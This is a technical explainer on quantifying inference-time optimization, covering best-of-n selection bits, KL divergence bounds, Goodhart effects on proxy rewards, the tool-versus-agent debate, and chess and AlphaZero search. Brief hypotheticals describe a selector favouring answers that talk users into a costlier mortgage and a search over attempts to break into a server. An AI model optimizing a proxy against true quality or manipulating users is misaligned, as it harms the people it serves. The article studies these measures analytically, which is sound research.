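# Measuring how hard an AI system optimizes at inference: selection bits, divergence from a base policy and search effort

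## What would a number for optimization at inference measure?

Optimization at inference is the work an AI system does, while it runs, to find a better output than the first one it would have produced. Inference means running a finished model. A chess program does this work when it examines thousands of continuations before moving. A language model does it when it drafts several answers and keeps one, or reasons for many pages before replying. Researchers have proposed several numbers for how hard a system optimizes in this way, based on quite different ideas of what to count.

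The amount matters in practice because the same model can do much better or worse depending on how much work it does per question. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They allowed each attempt 5 to 30 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), which is ten to a thousand times the usual limit. Scores kept rising well past that usual limit on the FrontierMath problems and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, but the extra tokens helped less on some other benchmarks. The researchers conclude that evaluators should report a model's capability as a curve over run-time computation. However, tokens measure how much computation a system uses, and a system can use a great many of them rereading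 the same file.

### One question, sixteen answers

Suppose a user asks a language model which of two mortgages will cost less. The model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and the software draws one according to those probabilities, so asking the same question twice can produce different replies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each output in each situation. A language model fits this definition, and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses "language model" and "policy" interchangeably.

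Suppose the system draws 16 answers independently and passes each to a reward model, a second model trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. The system then returns only the answer with the highest predicted rating. This is best-of-n sampling with n = 16, and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* calls it perhaps the simplest way to optimize such a rating. The policy before any selection is the base policy (many papers write "reference policy"), and it is the zero point for the measurements.

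Selecting among a model's answers gives the user a different policy without changing the model. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) treats selection at inference this way, as an operation that turns one policy into another. The new policy can differ greatly from the old one. Suppose the reward model gives only two ratings, high and low, and a single answer from the base policy has a 10% chance of the high one. The chance that sixteen draws all get the low rating is 0.9^16, or about 0.185, so best-of-16 returns a high-rated answer about 81% of the time.

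The user wanted to know which mortgage costs less, not which answer rates highest. The rating is a proxy score, the number that the selection maximizes in place of true quality, which here means being right and useful. Developers use a proxy because measuring true quality would require someone to check all 16 answers carefully for every question.

Optimizing harder for a proxy score can eventually make the results worse by the standard the proxy stands in for. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, with 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 problems. As n grew, the average proxy score of the selected answer kept rising, but the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell. A higher number for how hard a system optimizes therefore means that it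 gets more of what the proxy score rewards, and not necessarily more correct answers.

### Training and running

Training is also optimization, and usually involves far more of it than inference does. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its policy, until its outputs score well on some objective. Best-of-n is applied after training and leaves the weights unchanged. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) likewise distinguishes fine-tuning, which changes the base policy, from methods that keep it fixed and use more computation when the model generates its output.

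An operator can sample 16 answers to one question and 64 to the next, but pays for the samples each time. A developer pays for training once, and it affects every later answer. People without access to the model's weights can also use selection. Schweisthal and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer that rents a language model from another company for its in-car assistant. The manufacturer cannot retrain the model, but it can draw several replies and pick one.

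Choosing among many candidates at run time and training a model by reinforcement learning can produce comparable results. OpenAI compared two versions of WebGPT, its system for answering questions by browsing the web. One used best-of-64, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. The best-of-64 version did better, which OpenAI suggests may be partly because it could visit many more websites. A measure that counts only the candidates drawn at run time would give the first version a reading of 64 and the second a reading of 1, although both versions' answers resulted from considerable optimization. Optimization that training has stored in the weights is called amortized optimization, and it is a persistent problem for every measure that starts from a base policy.

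Abram Demski makes a related point in *Selection vs Control*, an essay on two meanings of "optimizer". A system that steers well is very often the product of a search, whether or not it runs a search of its own. A chess program does search during the game by comparing explicit options, but it can't take back a move once it has played it.

### Why a degree and not a yes or no

An older debate about AI risk divided systems into two kinds. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk, had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool, reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It scores several routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it.

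Karnofsky also described the distinction between tools and agents as a pair of two-step programs, which Gwern Branwen quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The first step, worded identically in both, is to calculate which action would maximize some parameter. The tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action. The distinction therefore depends on who acts on the result and leaves open how much search produced it. A program that compares five routes and one that compares five billion plans are both tools if they only display their results.

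Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, disputed that first step. Karnofsky had sketched a loop over all possible actions, but no real planner can run such a loop on a hard problem. Even route-finding software takes shortcuts, so the answer depends on the search method as well as on the parameter. The answer is also hard to check. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full explanation is a tree of billions of move sequences, so the user can decline the advice but cannot really examine it. Branwen adds that a network which never acts on the outside world still makes many choices inside a single computation, such as which parts of its input to focus on, how long to keep computing, and which continuations of a sentence to explore before settling on one.

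That argument shows that calling a program a "tool" gives no information about how much selection went into its output. It does not show that tools are dangerous, and Karnofsky would presumably reply that a program with nothing to gain from misleading the driver is safe however many routes it considers. A good deal of later work describes systems by degree instead of by label. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, bases agency on three properties that vary by degree: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses four (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) and profiles systems as different as the Go program AlphaGo and a Waymo self-driving car. These schemes rank systems or sort them into levels, but unlike the measures of optimization,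 they do not supply a unit.

### Bits, nats and KL divergence

The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times you have to double 1 to reach it, measured in bits. Sixteen takes four doublings, so log₂ 16 = 4 bits. An event with a probability of 1 in 16 therefore has an improbability of 4 bits, and two such independent events have a joint probability of 1 in 256, or 8 bits. Bits are useful mainly because they add when the probabilities of independent events multiply. Many machine learning papers use logarithms to base e (about 2.718) instead, which are measured in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so 4 bits are about 2.77 nats.

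Counting candidates requires nothing more than that. Comparing two policies requires the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence for short. It is the average, over outputs of the new policy, of the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy makes them than the base policy did. With π for the new policy, π₀ for the base policy and y for an output:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

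A coin is enough to see how it behaves. The base policy is a fair coin, and the new policy comes up heads 90% of the time. Heads has become 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely, and log₂ 1.8 is 0.848. Tails has become 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely, and log₂ 0.2 is −2.322. The average has to use the new coin's own frequencies:

$$0.9 \times 0.848 + 0.1 \times (-2.322) = 0.763 - 0.232 = 0.531 \text{ bits}$$

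The divergence of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time from a fair coin is thus about 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats. An unchanged coin has a divergence of zero, and a coin that always lands heads has a divergence of exactly 1 bit, the maximum possible from a fair coin. The direction of the comparison also matters, since the divergence of a fair coin from the 90% coin is 0.74 bits.

OpenAI states that this average, the KL divergence, "measures how much optimization we have done" and supports the claim with a simple case. Suppose a system keeps drawing outputs until one falls into some target set, then returns that output. Its divergence from the base policy is minus the logarithm of the probability that a single draw falls into the set, so the divergence is larger when the set is less probable. In the mortgage example, one draw in ten gets a high rating, so a system that keeps drawing until it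 gets a high-rated answer has a divergence of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits.

The same quantity can also measure how far a policy has drifted from the base policy. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) want the divergence to be small because a policy that has stayed close to the base policy has largely kept the base policy's abilities. Since the divergence can measure either effort or drift, it is worth checking which one a particular claim needs.

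### Four numbers for one system

The table defines four quantities and gives their values for the mortgage question, with 16 answers and one answer in ten rated highly.

| Quantity | What it records | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | How many outputs the system chose from; the base-2 logarithm of this number is the selection bits. | log₂ 16 = 4 bits |
| Divergence from the base policy | How far the selection shifted the probabilities of the outputs. | 2.0 bits |
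| Size of the search tree | How many options the system considered at each step, and how many steps ahead it looked. | 16 options, one step: 16 endpoints |
| Rarity of the result | How seldom the default process would do at least as well; in bits, this is optimization power. | 3.3 bits for a high-rated answer, 0 for a low-rated one |

These figures differ because they measure different things, not because of an arithmetical mistake. The divergence is 2.0 bits, below the 3.3 bits of the system that draws until it succeeds, because best-of-16 stops after 16 tries and returns a low-rated answer nearly a fifth of the time. Counting candidates gives 4 bits because the count does not depend on their ratings. The question of how many bits of optimization a system applied therefore has no answer until the measure is specified.

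The example also suits these measures because its answers are separate and easy to count. McFadyen and colleagues distinguish parallel work, spread over several independent attempts, from serial work within one long attempt. In their experiments, a model could submit up to 999 answers within a single attempt and revise each based on the earlier ones. Because each answer can depend on earlier ones, they are not independent draws from a base policy. When a model reasons at length without submitting anything, it is unclear what would count as a candidate.

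### Danger or work

We can ask whether each of the four numbers measures how dangerous the optimization is, or only how much work the system did.

The entries in the table depend on how many outputs the system compared and how common high scorers were under the base policy, not on what the score rewards. For example, the reward model could be replaced with one that gives its high rating to answers that talk the user into the more expensive mortgage. If one in ten answers from the base policy were of that kind, and the language model and the 16 draws stayed the same, every entry would be unchanged.

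A measure of how hard a system optimizes can be useful even though it doesn't show what the system is optimizing for, just as speed limits save lives even though a speedometer doesn't show where a car is going. Bengio and colleagues argue that more dangerous plans take more computation to find, so the risk grows with the computing resources that developers devote to agentic systems. But the same paper proposes a system without goals that should become safer with more computation, because its answers should become more accurate. On this view, the amount of computation predicts danger only in a goal-directed system, meaning one whose behaviour an observer can predict well by assuming that it serves some goal.

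A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, the 2008 post that proposed rarity as a measure, uses "power" for the effect a mind has on the world, however it works inside, and "effort" for the resources a particular search method uses. Danger is presumably closer to power, but three of the four quantities can be calculated from the system's procedure or its output probabilities alone. The fourth takes the world into account only through a ranking of outcomes that somebody has to supply.

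If a number measures danger, two systems with the same score should carry roughly the same risk, and lowering a system's score should make it safer. A number that fails this test could still measure how much work a system does, but not necessarily. Picking one of sixteen one-line answers about a mortgage and picking one of sixteen day-long attempts to break into a server both count as 4 selection bits, although the second involves far more work and risk.

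## How many bits does best-of-n selection apply?

Drawing sixteen answers and returning the best one applies 4 selection bits, but its KL divergence from the base policy is at most 2.65 bits, for any question and any proxy score. Researchers quoted the formula behind this figure for several years as the exact divergence, until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound.

### Deriving the formula

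Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change which output wins. We can therefore replace each output's score with its quantile u, the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher. An output at u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the base policy's outputs. We assume for now that the outputs form a continuum with no ties. The quantile of a single draw from the base policy is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1 over that interval.

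The winner of n draws lands below u only if all n draws do. One draw lands below u with probability u, so n independent draws all do with probability uⁿ. The winner's density is the derivative of uⁿ, which is n·uⁿ⁻¹.

With n = 16, the density is 16 at u = 1, about 3.3 at u = 0.9 and about 0.0005 at the median. It crosses 1 near u = 0.83, so best-of-16 makes the top 17% of outputs more likely and the rest less likely.

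Because the base policy's density is 1, n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the likelihood ratio between the new policy and the old one. The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm under the new policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln u\,du$$

The function inside the last integral is the derivative of uⁿ ln u − uⁿ/n, which goes from 0 at u = 0 to −1/n at u = 1. The integral is therefore −1/n, and

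$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}\ \text{nats}$$

Best-of-n's divergence from the base policy is at most 1 nat (1.44 bits) below log n, so beyond small n each doubling of the number of candidates adds close to one bit. OpenAI remarks that one might naively have guessed log n, because best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution. A system that always returned a random output from the top sixteenth would have a divergence of exactly 4 bits. Best-of-16 has a lower divergence because it misses the top sixteenth with probability (15/16)¹⁶, or about 36%.

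| Candidates, n | Selection bits, log₂ n | Formula in nats | Formula in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.84 | 2.65 |
| 64 | 6 | 3.17 | 4.58 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 5.91 | 8.52 |
| 60,000 | 15.87 | 10.00 | 14.43 |

The selection bits, log n, are the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio between the best-of-n policy and the base policy, because the ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ peaks at u = 1, where it equals n. The same limit also follows from counting draws. Best-of-n can return an output only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single draw. If the base policy produces some harmful reply once in a million answers, best-of-1,000 produces it at most once in a thousand, even if the proxy score ranks it above everything else. The KL divergence instead describes the typical shift, averaged over the outputs the new policy returns.

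The divergence from best-of-n grows slowly with n, as the last row of the table shows. OpenAI's researchers could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning in tasks such as summarization before true quality began to fall, and they estimated that best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples per answer to reach the same divergence. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) lists best-of-n policies ranging from 1.2 nats at n = 8 to 5.2 nats at n = 512, and policies trained by reinforcement learning ranging from 1.8 to 19 nats. By the formula, reaching 19 nats with best-of-n would take roughly 485 million samples for each summary.

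### The coin that breaks the equality

The 2020 summarization paper describes its best-of-n divergences as computed analytically from the formula, and many later papers did the same. OpenAI had given the formula on the condition that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single output has a positive probability. Every output a language model can produce has a positive probability, so the equality never strictly applied to language models, although it can come very close.

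Beirami and colleagues show how far off it can be with a fair coin. The base policy returns heads or tails with equal probability, and the score prefers heads. Best-of-n returns tails only if every toss lands tails, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. With ten tosses that is 1 in 1,024, and the divergence is

$$\frac{1023}{1024}\log_2\frac{1023}{512} + \frac{1}{1024}\log_2\frac{1}{512} \approx 0.998 - 0.009 = 0.99\ \text{bits}$$

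The formula gives 2.02 bits. With a thousand tosses it gives 8.52 bits, while the true divergence is still just under 1 bit, the maximum for any coin. More tosses increase the formula's result without limit but barely change the behaviour.

On the quantile line, tails takes up 0 to 0.5 and heads takes up 0.5 to 1. In the continuous derivation, best-of-10 strongly favours a draw at 0.99 over one at 0.6. The formula counts that preference as divergence, which makes its result too high, because both draws are heads and the user receives the same output either way.

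The general proof works the same way. An output with base probability p occupies an interval of length p on the line, from a to b, and best-of-n returns it with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. The continuous density rises across that interval, and the formula counts the rise toward the divergence even though the whole interval represents a single output. Each output therefore contributes an excess of zero or more, and these excesses add up to the gap between the formula and the true divergence. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) adopts this correction and cites the formula as an inequality.

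### When the bound is tight and when it fails

Beirami and colleagues prove that if every output has a different score, the gap is at most 2n(n−1) nats times the probability that two independent draws from the base policy match. A batch of n draws contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so this bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs in the batch. The probability of a match can't exceed the probability of the most likely output, so the formula is nearly exact when n² times the most likely output's probability is well below 1.

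If no answer has a base probability above one in a million, the gap is below 0.0005 nats at n = 16. At n = 1,000 the same theorem allows a gap of 2 nats, which is too large to be a useful guarantee, but the formula can be accurate even where the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Beirami and colleagues computed the divergence exactly for base policies with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 equally likely outputs. The formula was accurate as long as n stayed well below the number of outputs, and the true divergence levelled off once n reached about that number.

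As n grows, best-of-n returns the highest-scoring output almost every time, so the divergence approaches minus the logarithm of that output's base probability. If that probability is 1 in 100, the limit is 6.64 bits. The formula has no such limit and gives 11.85 bits at n = 10,000. Once n times the probability of the best output is much greater than 1, the gap between the formula and the true divergence grows roughly as the logarithm of that product.

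The divergence can also level off and then rise again as n grows. One of the paper's constructed examples has five possible outputs. The best has probability 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. With n = 100, the system nearly always returns the second-best output, and the divergence is about 2 bits, whereas the formula gives 5.2. The divergence climbs toward 13.3 bits only when n is large enough for the samples to regularly include the best output. An operator who saw the divergence barely change between n = 20 and n = 200 might wrongly conclude that more samples could not change the system's behaviour.

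Beirami and colleagues also tried four real prompts, picked by hand, on Gemma 2, an open-weight Google language model with 9 billion parameters. For "What is the capital of France?", where a few replies carry most of the probability, the formula was loose even at about 20 samples. Because the prompts were hand-picked, the test shows that the problem occurs with ordinary questions but not how often.

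### Estimating the true divergence

Computing the true divergence directly would require the probability and the score of every possible output, which is hopeless for a language model. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs two things: n, and the probability ε that the base policy assigns to the output that won. The second is available to anyone who can read the model's token probabilities, since the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The estimate, in nats, is

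$$d_n(\varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)^n\left[\ln n + (n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \frac{n-1}{n}\right] + \left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right)\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

The expression treats the winner as a single block of width ε at the top of the quantile line. Its first half applies the continuous derivation to everything below the block. Its second half is the contribution of the block itself, where at least one of n draws lands with probability 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ. For the coin with ten tosses, ε is 0.5 whichever side wins, and the estimate is 0.991 bits against a true value of 0.989.

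The expression is a proven upper bound if ε is the base probability of the best output that exists. That probability is unknown in practice, so the estimator uses the base probability of the best output found. The estimator's average is conjectured to still be an upper bound, and this held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests. The estimate never exceeds the old formula, but it can be noisy when a rare high-scoring output appears in only some batches, so it is safer to average it over many batches.

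A company that rents a model may not be able to see token probabilities. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* gives a divergence estimator that uses only the candidates' scores. It applies to soft best-of-n, which picks the returned candidate at random, with chances that rise exponentially with the score. The estimate is log n minus the entropy of those chances, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the candidates. The estimate's average is a proven upper bound on the true divergence. That average exceeds the divergence the same method would have with unlimited samples by at most ln 2 nats (1 bit), and a numerical search suggests that the real limit is nearer 0.15 nats.

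Ordinary best-of-n is the limiting case in which the highest-scoring candidate is always selected. If k of the n candidates tie for the top score, the estimate reduces to log₂(n/k) bits. Without ties, this equals the selection bits, log₂ n, so the estimate is no improvement. It is more informative when many candidates tie. For ten tosses of the coin, it averages 1.08 bits, much closer to the true 0.99 than the formula's 2.02.

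### Win rates

Besides the divergence, we can measure the win rate, which is the probability that the output of best-of-n outscores a fresh draw from the base policy, with a tie counting as half a win. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most n/(n+1). If we draw n+1 outputs, give n to the selector and keep one as the fresh draw, each is equally likely to be the best, so the selector has the best one with probability n/(n+1).

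Best-of-16 therefore wins at most 94% of the time, and going to 1,000 candidates adds less than six percentage points. Ties lower the win rate here as well. In the coin example, it never rises above 75%, because the opponent also tosses heads half the time. All of these wins are decided by the proxy score, not true quality.

Win rates also make it possible to compare best-of-n with drawing until an output passes a threshold. If one output in ten passes, as in the mortgage example, the threshold method has a divergence of 3.32 bits, needs 10 draws on average and wins 95% of the time. When ties are negligible, best-of-n needs 19 draws to win 95% of the time, but its divergence is only 2.88 bits. Best-of-n therefore takes more draws to reach the same win rate but changes the behaviour less, so which method optimizes harder depends on whether we measure draws or divergence.

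In the threshold method, the number of draws can be used to estimate the divergence. Beirami and colleagues show that if the method stops at draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate of the divergence in nats. Stopping at the first draw gives an estimate of 0, and stopping at the tenth gives 2.83 nats. Because the system stops when it succeeds, a long run is evidence that passing outputs are rare. In best-of-n, the number of draws provides no such evidence because the operator fixes it in advance.

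### Ties, continuous outputs and other divergences

The proof by Beirami and colleagues assumes a finite set of outputs in which no two outputs have the same score. Both assumptions can fail in practice. Image generators can produce a continuum of outputs, and a verifier that only returns pass or fail gives the same score to many different answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the upper bound to both cases.

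The extension uses the data processing inequality, a standard result that applying the same operation to two random quantities can't increase the divergence between them. Mroueh starts from idealized continuous scores, for which the formula is exact, and treats the actual scores and outputs as the results of further operations on them. These operations include merging many positions on the quantile line into one output and picking at random among tied candidates. Equality holds if nothing merges, which requires a continuum of outputs, each with its own score.

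The same argument works for other ways of comparing two policies, because each is a different average of the likelihood ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹. The table gives some of these upper bounds, with their values for sixteen candidates.

| Measure | What it records | Upper bound | Value at n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the base policy | Average log of the likelihood ratio | ln n − (n−1)/n | 2.65 bits |
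| Rényi divergence of order 2 | Log of the average likelihood ratio | ln(n²/(2n−1)) | 3.05 bits |
| Rényi divergence as the order grows without limit | Log of the maximum likelihood ratio | ln n | 4 bits |
| Total variation | Largest change in the probability of any event | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.78 |
| KL divergence in the opposite direction | The base policy's divergence from best-of-n | n − 1 − ln n | 17.6 bits |

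The Rényi divergence has an adjustable order, and higher orders give more weight to the outputs whose probability rose most. At order 1 it equals the KL divergence, which is 2.65 bits for best-of-16, and as the order increases it approaches the log of the maximum likelihood ratio, which is 4 bits. The value in the last row is large because best-of-16 almost never returns the mediocre outputs that make up most of what the base policy produces. This value grows almost in proportion to n, so anyone quoting a divergence should give its direction.

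Mroueh also bounds how much a given divergence can raise the average proxy score. If the base policy's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average can rise by at most σ√(2D), where D is the KL divergence in nats. For best-of-16 the limit is 1.92σ, and the actual average gain with normally distributed scores is 1.77σ. For best-of-1,000 the limit is 3.44σ and the gain is 3.24σ, so generating about 62 times as many candidates less than doubles the gain. At a given divergence, the limit depends only on the spread of scores under the base policy, so no other method of selection or training can exceed it.

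### Counting attempts and counting change

When many candidates are duplicates, the number of candidates can be large while the KL divergence, which measures how much the attempts changed the system's behaviour, stays small. If a system draws 1,000 replies to the question about France and gets "Paris" every time, it has applied 9.97 selection bits, but its divergence is practically zero.

Tied scores have the same effect even when all the candidates are different, and they are easier to overlook. Because of ties, best-of-16 has a divergence of 2.0 bits in the mortgage example instead of 2.65, although sixteen paragraphs about mortgages would hardly ever match word for word. With 1,000 candidates, about 100 would share the high rating, and the system would in effect pick one of them at random. The divergence would be 3.32 bits, compared with 8.52 from the formula. The estimator based on the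 winner's probability would give a value close to the formula's, because each paragraph is very improbable. The estimator based on scores would give the correct value, since log₂(1000/100) is 3.32. Coding systems that select programs by running tests have such ties whenever many candidates pass.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* isolates the role of the base policy in a small experiment on soft best-of-n with eight possible outputs. The researchers kept the base policy, the number of candidates and the range of scores fixed, and changed only which outputs got the high scores. The divergence was fairly small when the high scores went to outputs already common under the base policy and much larger when they went to rare ones, so an operator who reports only n omits this difference.

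Because the formula can only overstate the divergence, a safety team that knows only n can use it to show that a system has stayed close to a tested base policy. For the same reason, earlier papers, which plotted the gains of best-of-n against the formula, made the method look slightly worse than it was. But a developer can't show that a system searched hard for unusual answers just by citing n = 1,000, because the true divergence could be anywhere from 0 to 8.52 bits. Measuring it requires looking at the candidates.

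## How do search depth and branching convert into bits?

Best-of-n compares finished outputs, so its selection bits depend only on n. A chess program instead builds a search tree of its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on. If every step offers b options (the branching factor) and the search runs d steps deep (the depth), the tree has b^d paths, and picking one takes log₂(b^d) = d·log₂ b bits.

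*A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives the average number of legal moves in a chess position as about 35. Each move by one player, which chess programmers call a ply, therefore adds 5.13 bits. A four-ply search has 35⁴ endpoints (about 1.5 million), or 20.5 bits, and a 20-ply search comes to 102.6 bits.

This conversion treats the search as a single best-of-n over all complete paths, but serious chess programs don't compare every path.

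### Pruning

Alpha–beta pruning is the standard way to search a game tree, and it returns the same value as a search of every path while skipping most of them. Suppose the program has found that move A leads to a level game. It then examines move B and finds that the first reply it checks lets the opponent force checkmate. B is already worse than A, so the program skips the other 34 replies to B and everything that follows them.

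How much it can skip depends on the order in which it examines the moves. Marsland cites a proof by Knuth and Moore that if the best move always comes first, the number of endpoints falls from b^d to

$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

where the brackets round d/2 up and down. The two powers correspond to two things the program has to establish. To show that it can do at least this well, it fixes one good move for itself at each turn and checks every reply. To show that it can't do better, it fixes one good reply for the opponent and checks every move of its own. In a four-ply tree each check covers 35² = 1,225 lines, and one line belongs to both, which leaves 2,449. That is 11.3 bits instead of 20.5. With the worst ordering, the program examines all 1.5 million endpoints and plays an equally good move.

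An extra ply also doesn't add a fixed number of bits. In the best case, going from three plies to four raises the count from 1,259 to 2,449, which adds about 1 bit. Going from four to five raises it to 44,099, which adds 4.2 bits.

Alpha–beta's move is provably as good as the one a full search would find, so the result takes all 1.5 million paths into account, which could justify the larger figure. But if we count everything the result takes into account, we should count plans instead of paths, because the opponent chooses every second move. A plan for a four-ply search consists of a first move and an answer to each of 35 possible replies, which makes 36 choices and 35³⁶ plans. By that count, a program that examined 2,449 endpoints has applied 185 bits.

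Programmers usually measure the tree instead. The effective branching factor is the number of times more positions a program examines when its depth goes up by one. In the forum post *Branching Factor of top engines* (2013), Kai Laskos ran several chess programs on 30 positions each. The program Houdini 3 examined 4.5 million positions on average at 15 plies and 226 million at 21, and Laskos gives its average branching factor as 1.86. At 20 plies it examined 100.5 million positions, or 26.6 bits. (Multiplying 20 plies by log₂ 1.86 would give only 17.9 bits, because the tree grows faster in the early plies.)

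Alpha–beta alone can't explain a figure that low, since even its best case at 20 plies is 5.5 × 10¹⁵ endpoints. Programs reach it partly by searching unpromising moves less deeply. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions* describes a typical scheme, which searches the first three or four moves at full depth and many of the rest at reduced depth. This can often bring the effective branching factor below 2, but the program is no longer guaranteed to find the move a full-depth search would choose, because that move may look poor at reduced depth. Programs also follow some exchanges of pieces beyond the nominal depth. The meaning of "depth 20" therefore depends on the program, and two programs searching to that depth may do very different amounts of work.

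### The program still plays only one move

After the search, the program plays one of its 35 moves. Take a player who moves uniformly at random as the base policy. The program's chosen move has gone from a probability of 1/35 to 1, so the KL divergence is log₂ 35, or 5.1 bits. The same 20-ply search now has four different sizes:

| What we count | Number | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every path through the tree | 7.6 × 10³⁰ | 102.6 |
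| Endpoints under alpha–beta, best case | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ | 52.3 |
| Positions that Houdini 3 examined, on average | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 26.6 |
| Legal moves from which the program picks | 35 | 5.1 |

The divergence would be 5.1 bits if the program looked only one ply ahead, always picked the worst move, or always picked the legal move that comes first in alphabetical order. Each of these programs would diverge from the random player by about 205 bits over a game of 40 moves.

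Depth does not affect this number because looking further ahead changes the scores of the 35 candidate moves but not how many there are. Marsland reproduces a position in which Black is bound to lose the queen but can delay the loss by putting four pawns in the way, one after another. White captures each pawn, so the delay takes eight plies. An eight-ply search can therefore stop just before White takes the queen, and the program scores the position as if Black had lost four pawns but saved the queen. A deeper search would show that Black loses the queen as well as the pawns, and might well choose another move. Both searches select a single move with certainty, so their divergence from the random player is the same.

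A better base policy makes the divergence reflect search depth, but only partly. The policy has to give every move some probability, and more to moves that look good. A shallow program that always plays the same move in a given position is unsuitable, because the divergence is zero when the deeper search agrees with it and infinite when it doesn't. The neural networks inside modern chess programs do give suitable probabilities, and some play well without any explicit search. If the search settles on a move to which the network gave 50%, the divergence is 1 bit; if the network gave it 1%, the divergence is 6.6 bits. Deeper search therefore affects the measure when it overturns the network's ranking. But an hour of search that confirms the network's 50% favourite still gives 1 bit, the same as playing that move without searching.

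### More simulations loosen the pull of the prior

DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero combines such a network with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree one path at a time. Each path, or simulation, starts from the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here Q is the search's current estimate of the move's value, P is the probability the network gives the move (the prior), N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term steers simulations toward moves the network favours, and it is smaller for moves the search has already tried many times. AlphaZero then chooses each move with probability proportional to the number of simulations that visited it.

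AlphaZero's designers made this rule by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the resulting shares of visits approximate the policy y that maximizes

$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, y), \qquad \lambda = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{A+N}$$

where A is the number of legal moves. The sum is larger when the policy favours moves with high values. The other term is a penalty for moving away from the prior, and λ sets its weight. By the formula, λ rises until the number of simulations equals the number of legal moves, then falls, eventually as 1/√N. From then on, running four times as many simulations halves the weight of the penalty.

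Suppose that there are 35 legal moves and that c = 1. The network gives 90% to move X, 10% to move Y and practically nothing to the others. The search values X at 0.5, Y at 0.6 and no other move above 0.5. Solving the problem above for three budgets gives:

| Simulations | λ | Probability of Y | KL divergence from the prior | log₂ of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.074 | 43% | 0.5 bits | 6.6 bits |
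| 800 | 0.034 | 71% | 1.5 bits | 9.6 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 91% | 2.6 bits | 13.3 bits |

Running a hundred times as many simulations adds 6.6 bits to the count but only 2.1 bits to the divergence. The divergence cannot exceed log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, because the network already assigned Y a probability of 1 in 10. In a real search, the values would also change as the tree grew, which could shift the policy in either direction.

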